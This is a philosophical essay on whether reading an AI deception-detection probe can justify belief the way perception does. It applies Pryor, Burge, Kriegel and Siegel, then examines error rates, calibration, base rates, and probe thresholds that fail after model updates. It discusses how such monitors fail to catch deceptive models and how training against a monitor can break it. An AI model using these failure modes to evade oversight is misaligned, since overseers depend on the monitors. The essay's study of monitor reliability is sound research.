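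One objection to Pryor's view is that all observation is "theory-laden". Believing that an object is a carrot can make it look more orange, but sunglasses also change how things look without justifying anyone's beliefs. Knowing that the light in a room is reddish can defeat the justification for believing that a wall is red, but this doesn't show that the justification depended on beliefs about the light. Pryor would have to give up his view only if all justification from the senses had to depend partly on background theory, and he thinks the usual arguments don't establish this.

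Dogmatism covers the cup but not the fuel tank because immediate perceptual justification extends only to propositions that Pryor calls *perceptually basic*. A proposition is perceptually basic if a person seems to perceive that it is so, but not by seeming to perceive that something else is so. People say they can see that there is a policeman ahead, but they see this by seeing a figure in a blue coat and relying on what they know about how the police dress. Similarly, someone might "see" from a student's face that she has passed her exam. A proposition about the position of the gauge's needle may be perceptually basic, but one about the state of the tank isn't.

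Pryor's distinction is therefore not between seeing and reading an instrument. It groups the belief about the policeman with the belief that the tank is empty, although seeing the policeman involves no instrument. Even the belief that there is a cup may need support from other beliefs too, if visual experience represents only the surfaces facing the viewer and not whole objects. Pryor leaves that question to psychologists.

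### Burge's entitlement

In *Entitlement*, Burge agrees that perceptual beliefs don't need support from other beliefs, but for different reasons. He uses *warrant* for the good standing that a belief needs to be knowledge. He calls warrant that comes from reasons "justification" and warrant without reasons *entitlement*, which is what ordinary perceivers have.

For Burge, a reason is a proposition that could serve as a step in reasoning. A perceptual state can be accurate or inaccurate, but it isn't a proposition, so it can't be a reason. A child is entitled to believe that there is a ball in front of her because a sensory signal led to a perceptual state, which led to the belief, and because the system that produced them works properly and is reliable. That reliability must come from how the system is related to the things it represents, not from accident. The child doesn't have to be able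 to describe any of this.

Burge and Pryor would disagree about someone whose visual system had never been reliable in any relevant way. Pryor believes her experiences would still justify her beliefs, although he doesn't argue for this in his paper. Burge thinks there is no warrant without a reliable competence.

Burge's account allows for at least some instruments, since he takes seeing through glasses to be part of a person's own competence. But if a benevolent scientist secretly connected someone to a machine that finds truths, the machine's successes would not count as hers. Burge leaves harder cases open. The monitor seems closer to the secret machine than to the glasses, even though it is in plain view. The visitor is competent to see what is on the panel, but if his belief about the model is true, this is mostly thanks to the people who built the monitor.

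### Are the senses like anonymous letters?

In *The Limits of Experience*, Kriegel thinks dogmatists overlook a belief that nearly every adult has. He imagines someone waking from a nap in an unfamiliar, pitch-dark room. A voice asks her whether there is a laptop in the room, and she should suspend judgement. Then the lights come on, she has a vivid experience of a laptop in front of her, and the voice asks again. Now she should believe there is one.

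Dogmatists say that a perceptual experience alone can justify a belief. Kriegel says that it can do so only in combination with a justified standing belief that going by how things look usually leads to the truth. People have plenty of support for this standing belief. For example, when they go to where they seem to see their laptops, they usually end up using them. Kriegel suggests that the belief is so deep-seated that people don't notice they are relying on it.

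Kriegel supports his view with a story about Jimmy, who gets an anonymous letter every few days. One gives the population of Sri Lanka in the thirteenth century, and another says that Tasmania has 73 species of beetle. Jimmy believes them all, though he has no idea who sends them or why. His beliefs seem unjustified, even if he holds them only tentatively, until evidence turns up against them. Kriegel argues that an experience would be like one of these letters to someone who had no information about where experiences come from. Pryor says that perceptual experience has a special force that makes us feel we can just tell that things are so. Kriegel replies that this is only a feeling, and that justification must have some connection with how likely the belief is to be true.

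A reliabilist would look for that connection in the reliability of vision itself. Kriegel discusses an objection from Declan Smithies, who imagines the same scene happening to a brain in a vat. A computer gives the brain all its experiences, so its beliefs about laptops are false. Yet when it seems to see a laptop, its belief that one is there appears just as reasonable as the woman's. Smithies takes this as support for dogmatism, but Kriegel can explain it too, because the brain has the same standing belief as the woman and the same apparent history of success.

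If Kriegel is right, the beliefs about the cup and the fuel tank both rest partly on a belief about reliability. The visitor who believes an unexplained alarm is like Jimmy with his letters. But Kriegel admits that he still has to explain what justifies the belief about reliability. This is difficult because the woman finds out that she has hold of her laptop by seeing and touching it. If her experiences can't justify anything until she has good reason to trust them, it is hard to see how she could ever have acquired that reason. Kriegel hopes to solve this problem with a separate theory, on which people are directly acquainted with the facts that make their most basic beliefs true.

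There may be no way to get independent reasons for trusting the senses as a whole. This is less of a problem for instruments. A driver can check his fuel gauge against the amount he pumps into the tank, using his eyes and the pump's meter, so he can meet a requirement to have independent reasons for trusting the gauge. This difference is a good argument for not imposing the same requirement on perceivers, but it doesn't identify anything about perception that would justify a belief.

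### Four possible differences

When someone sees a cup, the cup itself seems to be in front of her, but when the analyst sees 0.93, only a number seems to be there. Kriegel describes believing one's eyes as taking an appearance at face value, which is unlike reasoning from one thing to another, and nobody can take 0.93 at face value as deception. This difference is real, but it is a poor guide to how much a reading supports. *Experience Generalized* (Norton, 2025) compares two 1940s radar displays. One looked like a map seen from above. The other showed a single blip whose height on the screen gave an object's distance, while the operator got the direction from the antenna. The second display looked nothing like a view of the surroundings, but Norton thinks it may have given better information about distances.

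Designers can make a reading look like a picture without adding any information. If the monitor's makers replaced the figure 0.93 with a drawing of a shifty face, an analyst might well say that the model looked dishonest, but she would have no more reason to believe it than she had with the number.

Another suggestion is that reading an instrument involves a belief about the display, while seeing involves no such belief about one's experience. As with the gas gauge, this is plausible only as a claim about what justification rests on, not about what people think. But justification can also rest on an intermediate belief when no instrument is involved, as with the policeman's coat.

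The senses also get constant correction, but that can't be what makes perceptual justification immediate. A person who misjudges where a cup is will knock it over within a second or two, and years of this have made reaching for cups very accurate, whereas the analyst may never learn whether the model was deceiving anyone. But people who see a star never get to reach for it, and seeing it still seems to justify them in believing that there is a light in the sky. Users of some instruments also find out about their mistakes very quickly. For example, a driver who ignores a parking sensor can hit something within seconds.

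Finally, people can check one sense against another, and one instrument against another. Someone who doubts that the cup is real can pick it up. Norton describes how a signal at LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors, counts as a detection only if the measurements at two sites about 3,000 kilometres apart are well correlated. But people don't seem to need a second sense to justify believing that a wall is red, even though only sight informs them about colours.

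People also sometimes trust instruments over their senses. In *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, Ahmed (2025) describes a football referee who has a perfect view of a foul but whose assistant disagrees with her, so they check the video to settle the matter. Ahmed also recounts Hasok Chang's history of the thermoscope, an early device for showing changes in temperature. People first trusted thermoscopes because they agreed with how warm things felt, and later used them to correct those feelings.

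### From spectacles to a probe score

The four differences don't all appear at the same point.

| Case | What seems to be in view | What one needs reason to believe about the image or display | How quickly mistakes show up | What else can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | The object | Nothing, in normal use | Almost at once | Touch and the other senses |
| Light microscope | The specimen, enlarged | Little, for a practised user, though stains and lens faults can mislead | Quickly, if the user moves the specimen | Mostly other instruments |
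| Infrared camera | The object's outline, with colours standing for temperature | Which colours stand for which temperatures | Quickly, if the object is within reach | Touch, or a thermometer |
| Brain scan | A brain with bright patches | What the patches stand for and how researchers produced them | Rarely, in a single case | Other instruments, and behaviour |
| Gas gauge | A needle | Where the needle is and what its position indicates | Within days at most | Looking in the tank |
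| Probe score | A number | What the number is and what it indicates | Often never | The model's behaviour, records and other tools |

The object drops out of view in stages. With the infrared camera, a warm pipe still looks like a pipe, but its warmth appears as orange, and a different colour scheme would have made it blue. A belief about the display clearly begins to matter here, since someone who doesn't know the colour scheme learns nothing about the temperature. The microscope, earlier in the sequence, is the first case where we can't check the result with our senses, though we can again with the infrared camera and the gauge. Quick correction is largely impossible with the brain scan but becomes possible again with the gauge.

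Instruments don't fall on a single scale from seeing to reading. A brain scan looks much more like a view of its object than a gas gauge does, but it is much easier to find out that a gauge is wrong. A probe score is at the end furthest from seeing in all four respects.

In *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* (2007), Adina Roskies pointed out that the appearance of a brain scan can mislead. Someone can tell what a cup looks like from a photograph without knowing how cameras work, because the photograph shares many of the cup's visible features. But the activity of brain cells has no visible appearance for an image to share. Functional magnetic resonance imaging detects changes in a magnetic signal that depend on the oxygen in the blood, which changes a few seconds after the cells become more active. Researchers typically compare the signal during two tasks, such as reading words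 and looking at a cross. They run a statistical test at each of thousands of points and colour the points where the result passes a threshold they have chosen.

A bright patch in a brain image means that the signal differed between two tasks by more than a certain amount. If the researchers had chosen another threshold or comparison task, the patch might have been larger or absent. Roskies argues that the images make the inferential distance between picture and brain activity seem much shorter than it is. Viewers can take the brain's shape more or less at face value, and they then treat the coloured patches the same way. Nobody would mistake a bare number like 0.93 for a photograph of deception, though displaying it in a panel headed "deception" may have an effect similar to the image's.

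### What counts as observation?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether scientists *observe* what they find with instruments. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that people observe only what they can perceive with their unaided senses, and merely detect other things. He counted seeing Jupiter's moons through a telescope as observation because astronauts could see them from close up. Nobody could see an electron unaided from any position, so he considered electrons unobservable. A language model's internal states would presumably be unobservable on his view too.

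Ahmed reports that Paul Churchland objected that people cannot observe some things because they are far away and others because they are too small. In both cases, people have to reason beyond their evidence, and it is not clear why one kind of reasoning should be more trustworthy than the other.

In 1982, Dudley Shapere gave a much broader account of observation, based on the practice of astrophysicists. He held that something is directly observed if an appropriate receptor, which can be a machine, receives information from it that has travelled without interference. Neutrinos from the centre of the Sun pass through the rest of it almost undisturbed, so by this definition physicists who detect them on Earth observe the centre directly. Light produced at the centre interacts with so much matter on its way out that the light reaching Earth gives only indirect evidence about the centre.

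By this standard, engineers who copy a model's activations out of a computer's memory probably observe the activations directly, since copying doesn't change the numbers. But this applies only to their beliefs about the activations, not to beliefs about whether the model is deceptive.

Ahmed points out that Shapere also calls an observation "non-inferential" when scientists have no specific reason to doubt it. This third use of the term fits poorly with the idea of undisturbed transmission. Unlike directness, confidence comes in degrees. If physicists became equally sure of what sunlight shows about the Sun's centre, they would have to call that observation direct too, although the light would be as disturbed as before. Conversely, light from the Moon's mountains reached Galileo's telescope without interference, but many of his contemporaries rejected his claims about them because they didn't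 accept the assumptions he used to interpret the bright and dark spots, such as that the Moon reflects sunlight as the Earth does.

Elder, a philosopher whom Ahmed also discusses, makes a more cautious proposal. Physicists had indirect evidence of gravitational waves from a pair of orbiting stars long before LIGO announced its first direct detection in 2016. Elder says that confidence in LIGO's result rests mainly on understanding a detector that scientists built and can test by intervening in it, while the earlier result also relied on a model of stars that scientists can observe but not adjust. She does not claim that direct observations are always better.

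Ahmed doubts that control over the detector can mark the boundary. His example is a proposed telescope that would use the Sun's gravity as a lens to photograph planets around other stars. Its designers call the method direct imaging. If the Sun is part of the detector, nobody can control that part. If it isn't, astronomers have to reason from how the Sun bends the light, so the imaging is no longer direct.

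Ahmed concludes that calling an observation "direct" gives no general reason to trust it more. How much to trust an observation depends on how reliable the method is in the particular case and on the theories and assumptions scientists use to interpret the observation.

Norton would extend the word "experience" to instruments. He argues that experience has authority because it connects people to the world through a continuous physical process, and that sense organs were for a long time the best means available. As a teenager, he made gases at home and learned to recognise formaldehyde by its smell. A few years later, at an oil refinery, he took gas samples to a laboratory where a machine measured their composition, including hydrogen, which has no smell. He sees no reason to think that his nose had any authority that the machine lacked.

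This is a strong argument for trusting good instruments, but it doesn't show that we can learn from their readings without inference. Norton himself says an instrument must connect with its object in a way that lets people *infer* the object's properties. LIGO's scientists identify a collision of black holes by comparing the recorded curve with a library of curves calculated from general relativity. Without some reason to accept the calculations, they would have no reason to think the recorded curve came from black holes.

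Neither Norton nor Ahmed gives Pryor a reason to abandon his distinction between immediate and mediate justification, since immediate justification can be weak and mediate justification very strong. Someone who dips a hand in bathwater may have immediate justification for believing that the water is warm. A good thermometer gives her a better-supported belief about the temperature, even though this support rests on other things she has reason to believe.

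### Trained observers

Some philosophers think that, with enough practice, reading an instrument can become a way of perceiving. Brandom, developing an idea of Sellars's, describes in *Making It Explicit* (1994) a physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, a vessel in which particles leave trails of vapour. At first she reasons that the trail is hooked and mu-mesons leave hooked trails, so this is probably a mu-meson. With practice, she looks and simply reports a mu-meson. If someone challenges her, she can cite the shape of the trail, but she no longer starts from it. Brandom says that she observes mu-mesons. On this view, whether something is observable depends on how people have learned to report it, so something they could once only infer can become observable.

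Sellars applied the idea to internal states. He imagined a community whose members talked only about public behaviour until one of them, Jones, proposed that people act intelligently because of inner episodes, which he called thoughts. At first Jones inferred other people's thoughts from what they said and did. Then he taught them to report their own thoughts without first examining their behaviour. If people could learn to report states that were first proposed as part of a theory, perhaps an analyst could learn to report a model's deception in the same way.

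Churchland went further in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). He imagined beings whose eyes respond to infrared radiation and who see at a glance how hot things are. In his view, people learn which concepts to apply to their sensations, and they could learn to apply the concepts of physics. An engineer who has spent years using an infrared camera may already be a little like these beings.

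Norton gives a real example from January 1953, when James Watson saw one of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA. The image was a pattern of streaks and spots that looked nothing like a molecule, but Watson recalled realising instantly that only a helix could have produced the black cross in the middle. Norton warns that Watson's account is self-serving and unfair to Franklin, but thinks Watson probably could recognise a helix on sight.

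These examples make a good case that a trained belief can be uninferred, but a much weaker one that its justification is immediate. Suppose someone knows what mu-mesons are but has no reason to connect them with hooked trails. A psychologist has trained her, using sweets as rewards, to believe that one is present whenever she sees a hook. Her reports are as fast and accurate as the physicist's, but she is in much the same position as Mr Truetemp with his hidden thermometer. Anyone who thinks that Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified should say that the physicist's justification includes what she has learned about trails. A reliabilist who thinks that his beliefs are justified can say that the two women are equally justified.

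A defender of parity might reply that the same is true of cups, since a person who had no idea what cups look like would not be justified in believing that there was one on the table. This may be right, and Pryor allows for it, since he isn't sure that cups are perceptually basic. But if so, the physicist resembles the perceiver because both rely on background beliefs, and the comparison doesn't support the idea that either has immediate justification.

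Pryor's theory faces a more serious difficulty. He allows that training can change which propositions are basic, so an experienced viewer's visual experiences might represent a painting as expressionist. If a year at the monitor changed the analyst's experience so that it represented the model as deceiving someone, she would, on his theory, have immediate justification for believing that it was.

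It is doubtful that training could make an analyst see deception in a number. A viewer who learns to see more in an expressionist painting has the painting in front of her. The analyst doesn't have the model in front of her in that way, and it is hard to say how two digits could look like deception. If training did work, an analyst who had trained on a broken monitor could have the same experience. Pryor believes that perceptual justification doesn't depend on reliability, so he would have to say that she was immediately justified too, which is hard to accept. Burge could deny that she had any warrant because her competence was unreliable, and Kriegel would ask what reason she had to trust such experiences.

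Susanna Siegel offers another way to criticise the broken monitor's analyst. In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), she argues that some perceptual experiences result from inference. In one of her examples, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. It seems wrong for Jill to treat this experience as fresh evidence of his anger. Siegel holds that experiences formed in this way can be irrational and give less support to the beliefs based on them. Pryor thinks it makes no sense to ask whether an experience is justified. On his sunglasses comparison, Jill's earlier belief affects only what she experiences, and the experience then justifies her in believing that Jack is angry, as any other experience of an angry face would.

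Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* also casts doubt on how easily people can tell that a belief is uninferred. Siegel describes a man in a post office queue who suddenly thinks that the clerk is kind. He is responding to her tone of voice, her expressions and the way she handles the parcels, but he couldn't say so if asked. Siegel counts this as an inference because how well his conclusion is supported depends on what he is responding to. She rejects the common view that people who infer something must be able to become aware of why they are drawing the conclusion.

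If Siegel is right, the physicist's instant report and Watson's recognition of the helix may have been inferences. A person who remembers no reasoning may have reasoned without being aware of it.

With enough practice, the analyst can come to believe that the model is deceiving someone without any reasoning she is aware of. If inference requires awareness, her belief is non-inferential in the psychological sense. If Siegel is right that it doesn't, her belief may still be inferential. But practice alone doesn't make her justification immediate. If someone tells her afterwards which alarms were right, she may gain new reasons, but those reasons consist of what she knows about the alarms' record, so the justification they provide is mediate. Suppose the visitor took over her desk for a year and nobody ever told him whether an alarm had been right. By the end he would be as quick as she is,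 but the label on the panel would still be his only reason to think that a high score had anything to do with deception.

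## How do error rates and calibration change what a reading supports?

Unlike the visitor, an analyst who has read the monitor's trial results has a reason to trust its alarms. The strength of that reason depends on what the trials found and on facts about her own company that no trial could have revealed. Whether the trial transcripts were labelled correctly is a separate and serious question, but we can assume for now that the people who labelled them as deceptive or honest made no mistakes.

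### What a trial measures

In a trial, the makers run the monitor on transcripts already labeled deceptive or honest. The *detection rate* is the share of deceptive transcripts the monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest ones it flags. Both depend on the *threshold*, the score at which the alarm goes off. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

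A probe's makers have to decide which errors matter more, and what an alarm means depends partly on that choice. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user. They weighted false alarms on harmless questions about computer security less heavily than missed attacks.

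To compare instruments without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

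For example, a small trial might give three deceptive transcripts raw scores of 2.6, 0.9 and −0.4, and three honest ones 0.4, −0.8 and −2.2. There are nine possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript, and the deceptive one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags two of the deceptive transcripts and none of the honest ones. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change their order or the AUROC, but with the same threshold the monitor now flags all three deceptive transcripts and one of the honest ones.

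The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as if they were on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. An alarm also depends on which side of a fixed threshold the scores fall.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives examples of monitors that rank inputs well but make disappointing alarms. One monitor, which combined activations with text features to recognise high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate under 5 per cent, it caught only 64 per cent of those requests. This was partly because the threshold was stricter than necessary, with an actual false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent.

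AUROC and performance at a fixed threshold can move in opposite directions. Gao took a probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request and retrained it to prioritise performance at low false-positive rates. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to give 10 per cent false positives, the detection rate rose from 78 to 81 per cent and the false-positive rate fell. The result was exploratory, on data Gao had already inspected, and a similar attempt at 5 per cent made detection worse. But it is enough to show that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better performance at a given threshold.

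### Two kinds of calibration

*Instrument calibration* means establishing which values of the measured property correspond to which readings, and with what uncertainty. In *Calibration*, Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013) argue that until an instrument is correctly calibrated, its outputs are only marks with no definite physical meaning. They describe how astrophysicists record an instrument's readings for celestial objects whose properties are already well known, then use the relation between readings and properties to interpret its readings of unknown objects. Calibrating a deception monitor this way would require transcripts already known, by some means other than the monitor, to be honest or deceptive.

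*Probability calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a score is well calibrated in this sense, nine in ten of the transcripts that score 0.9 are deceptive. The score in this invented example is not:

| Score | Transcripts with about this score | Share that would be deceptive if the score were well calibrated | Share that is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 10% | 1% |
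| 0.5 | 120 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90% | 60% |

This score ranks transcripts quite well, since deception becomes more common as the score rises. But anyone who took 0.9 to mean a 90 per cent chance of deception would be much too confident. An analyst who had seen the table could correct for this by reading 0.9 as 60 per cent. A miscalibrated score is still useful to someone who knows how it is miscalibrated, but she also needs reason to believe that the correction is right.

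### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose the company's monitor flags 95 per cent of deceptive transcripts and 1 per cent of honest ones. (These figures are also invented.) It is tempting to conclude that an alarm is right 95 or 99 per cent of the time. But the two rates say how often the alarm goes off *given* that a transcript is deceptive or honest, and the analyst wants to know how likely deception is given that the alarm has gone off. Bayes' rule connects the two:

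P(deceptive | flagged) = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

Here t is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate, and b is the *base rate*, the share of transcripts that are deceptive. A batch of 100,000 transcripts illustrates the effect of the base rate.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Deceptive and flagged | Honest and flagged | Chance that a flagged transcript is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
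| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 95 | 2,997 | 3% |

The monitor is equally good in the first two rows, but in the second there are so many honest transcripts that the 1 per cent wrongly flagged far outnumber the deceptive ones. When deception is this rare, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1 to 3 per cent, which might look small in a trial report, makes an alarm about a third as likely to be right.

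The rule is simpler in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by t/f, which is 95 for this monitor when f is 1 per cent. If the odds start at 1 to 999, they become 95 to 999. An alarm therefore makes deception almost 90 times as likely as it was before, although only 9 per cent of alarms are right. That is a good reason to read the transcript, but not to believe that the model deceived anyone. The absence of an alarm is very informative at this base rate, since only five of nearly 99,000 unflagged transcripts are deceptive.

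The base rate also affects what a calibrated score means. Suppose a score of 0.93 was perfectly calibrated in a trial where half the transcripts were deceptive, and each kind of transcript, deceptive or honest, gets the same spread of scores in use as in the trial. If one transcript in ten is deceptive in use, a score of 0.93 would mean about a 60 per cent chance of deception. If one in a thousand is, it would mean a little over 1 per cent.

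### Whose error rate?

A real monitor's false-positive rate varies with the kind of input. On their test data, Kramár and colleagues found that their selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts, 1.23 per cent of very long ones, and 6.71 per cent of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as requests to explain a famous breach. It missed 8.58 per cent of short attacks. At these rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 130 if the only alternative is an ordinary coding prompt, but by about 14 if the only alternative is a harmless security question.

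The generality problem applies to error rates, because an average rate can hide large differences between kinds of cases. One of Gao's comparison monitors, which read only visible text, raised false alarms in 2.67 per cent of cases overall but in 14.29 per cent of those set in Slack, a workplace chat program.

Figures from live use are harder to interpret because usually nobody knows the right answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. A linear probe scored every exchange for harmful content and passed about 5.5 per cent of them to a second classifier that uses more computation. The whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges.

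These are *flag rates*, the shares of all traffic that the system flagged, correctly or not. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the system wrongly flagged at most about one harmless exchange in 2,000, which is low. But the flag rate doesn't show whether most of the flags were correct.

Even in a trial where the answers are known, the rates depend on what counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter meant to protect language models from malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. One configuration sent 68.5 per cent of all traffic to a human reviewer. Under one convention for counting the filter's decisions, that run had a false-positive rate of 11.70 per cent and a detection rate of 94.77 per cent. Under another, the rates were 1.51 and 0.80 per cent, which means the filter flagged malicious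 items less often than harmless ones, so a flag would have been weak evidence that an item was harmless.

### When the rates change

An analyst's error rates for her monitor may be out of date even if they were correct when measured. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on language models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to later versions of the models. In the worst case, an update to Mistral 7B, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

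Eighteen comparisons of this kind covered 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell to about an eighteenth of its old value in one, but the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Eight of the ten increases were in a group of nine comparisons where most of the updates turned a raw model into an assistant, which a company would probably not do to a model already in use. The other two were in the remaining nine comparisons, where nearly all the models were already assistants. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so it isn't clear that the kind of update caused the difference.

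Most of the damage occurred because the update shifted the scores of harmless prompts, as in the tiny trial above, and changed how spread out they were. For the second group, Shire and Kim preregistered a prediction that these two changes would account for the new false-positive rate. Their calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in about 90 per cent of the cases they checked.

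In the Mistral case, the detection rate also rose, from 40 to 79 per cent, but an alarm became weaker evidence that a prompt was harmful. An alarm multiplied the odds of harm by about 39 before the update and by only about 5 afterwards. A company that looked only at the detection rate might well think its monitor had improved.

The opposite happened in the comparison where false alarms became rarer. The detection rate fell from 74 to 37 per cent, but false alarms fell much more steeply, so each alarm became stronger evidence. The absence of an alarm became much weaker evidence that there was nothing to detect. An update can therefore make a monitor's alarms more trustworthy even as it causes the monitor to miss more of what it is meant to catch.

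A company can repair some of this damage by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1 per cent of them. In the first group, this brought the false-positive rate back to within about 2 per cent of its target every time, without new labels. The detection rate remained somewhat below its original level after the Mistral update, but was close to or above that level after the other updates in the group. The company has to notice the problem before it can make this repair, however. When Shire and Kim tested probes at many layers, a check based on AUROC detected only 2 per cent of the damaged cases. A check that estimated the false-positive rate from stored prompts detected 92 per cent, but also flagged about 10 per cent of the undamaged cases. Companies also change models in ways that directly affect their monitors, and training a system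 against a monitor can break the link between reading and state.

Error rates can also differ from what a company intended when the model hasn't changed. In Gao's main test, an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) read material containing planted instructions, and monitors predicted whether it would follow them. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao set the thresholds on one set of cases so that no more than 10 per cent of them would produce an alarm on a safe attempt. On new cases, between 18.7 and 20.0 per cent did. Gao calculated that if the two sets were alike, a gap as large as the smallest one observed would arise by chance less than twice in a thousand times.

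### How many cases does a trial need?

Another monitor in the same test ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant for 5 per cent false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 such cases, and so classed the evidence as insufficient. Gao was right to follow that rule, but two more cases would hardly have improved the monitor's result. If the cases were independent, a monitor with a true detection rate of 8 per cent would miss all 38 less than one time in twenty.

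A trial can also include too few honest cases. Suppose a company wants to be 95 per cent confident that its monitor flags no more than 5 per cent of honest cases. The most cautious threshold it can take from the trial is the highest score that any honest case received. This could still be too low if the trial included no cases from the top 5 per cent of honest scores. The chance that m independent honest cases all fall below that top 5 per cent is 0.95 to the power m, which first drops below 0.05 when m is 59. So the company needs at least 59 honest cases, or 299 to support a rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence.

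One of Gao's tests, on agents that use web browsers, had only 23 suitable cases for setting the threshold. That was too few for Gao's rule to give a usable threshold, so the monitor could not raise any alarms, which is the only reason its false-positive rate was zero.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one case. If a monitor checks ten steps of a harmless task, and each check independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 40 per cent of harmless tasks will set it off at least once. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a 5 per cent false-positive rate applies to steps or to tasks.

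### Stable accuracy, changing verdicts

A monitor's verdicts on individual cases may change even when its error rates are stable. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes to identify positive film reviews or spam, then ran the same models on the same inputs with different numerical precision and batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together). Neither change should affect a probe's verdict, but computers round the results of long calculations and may round them differently when they group the sums in another way.

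When the probes read activations at the end of the prompt, about one verdict in 1,300 changed between runs. When they read the twentieth token of the model's reply, 2.76 per cent changed, though accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average. The changes almost cancelled out, as 6,671 verdicts went one way and 6,813 the other.

Most of the verdicts that changed did so because the model had written something different. A tiny rounding difference can make a model choose a different word, which then affects the rest of the reply. At the twentieth token, 12.87 per cent of verdicts changed where the replies had diverged, compared with 0.15 per cent where the tokens matched at every point Khatri checked.

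This is less worrying for the analyst than the headline figure suggests. If the 0.93 is for the transcript in front of her, it doesn't matter that the model might have written a different one. Verdicts that change on identical text are mostly close to the threshold. However, Khatri used fairly easy tasks and expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work at low false-positive rates on harder cases.

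The remaining changes are slightly awkward for reliabilists. Suppose a borderline transcript set off an alarm only because the computer happened to process it with fifteen others. The method is equally reliable either way, so for a reliabilist the resulting belief should be as well justified as one based on any other alarm. Yet someone who knew why the alarm had gone off would put very little weight on it.

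### Is the base rate a premise?

In the invented example, given the same alarm, deception is 91 per cent likely at one base rate and 9 per cent at another. Does the analyst's justification then depend on justification for believing something about the base rate? If so, the analyst's justification is mediate.

Suppose two analysts have read the same trial results and see the same alarm. One has good evidence that one in ten transcripts at her company is deceptive, and the other has good evidence that one in a thousand is. The first should believe that the model is deceiving the user, and the second shouldn't. They differ only in what they have reason to believe about the base rate, so the base rate seems to be one of the first analyst's premises.

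Someone could reply that information about the base rate matters only as a defeater. Perhaps an alarm justifies the deception belief by default, and the second analyst has learned something that defeats that justification. Pryor thinks information about reddish light plays the same role for someone looking at a red wall.

The view that a low base rate is only a defeater seems wrong about a third analyst, who knows the trial results but has no idea how common deception is. It implies that she is justified in believing the alarm, since she has no information against it. But she knows only that the alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 95, not what the odds were. She can conclude that deception is more likely than it was before the alarm, but not that it is likely. She can't solve this by starting from even odds on the grounds that she knows nothing either way, because that is itself an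 assumption about the base rate. If she had divided the transcripts into honest, careless and deceptive ones, the same reasoning would have given her different starting odds.

Reliabilists have a better reply. They judge a process by the share of its beliefs that are true, and the last column of the Bayes table gives that share for the process of believing alarms. The base rate therefore affects justification even if nobody has an opinion about it. If one transcript in ten is deceptive, 91 per cent of the beliefs formed this way are true, and even the visitor's belief can be justified. If one in a thousand is deceptive, his belief is unjustified, and so is that of anyone else who simply believes the alarm.

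They can add that the premise view seems to prove too much. People's eyes sometimes mislead them too, so how often they are right when they think they see a cup depends on how common cups are. But it would be odd to say that people need some reason to think cups are fairly common in order to justifiably believe there is one on the table.

The arithmetic partly explains this difference. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one honest transcript in a million, 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be right even at a base rate of one in a thousand. Seeing a cup in good light may have a similarly low error rate. If so, two people who disagree widely about how common cups are should still reach almost the same conclusion, which would explain why people don't think about base rates when they look at a cup. It wouldn't show that perceptual justification is immediate, since a justification can depend on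 something that rarely makes a noticeable difference.

A familiar objection to the reliabilist reply is that if the company retrained its model and deception became much rarer, the analyst's beliefs would immediately lose their justification, even if she had excellent evidence that nothing had changed. Reliabilists may accept this, as they do for a monitor that has broken without any visible sign. But the analyst has to decide what to believe, and she can account for a base rate only if she has some information about it. The premise view therefore better explains what *she* has reason to believe.

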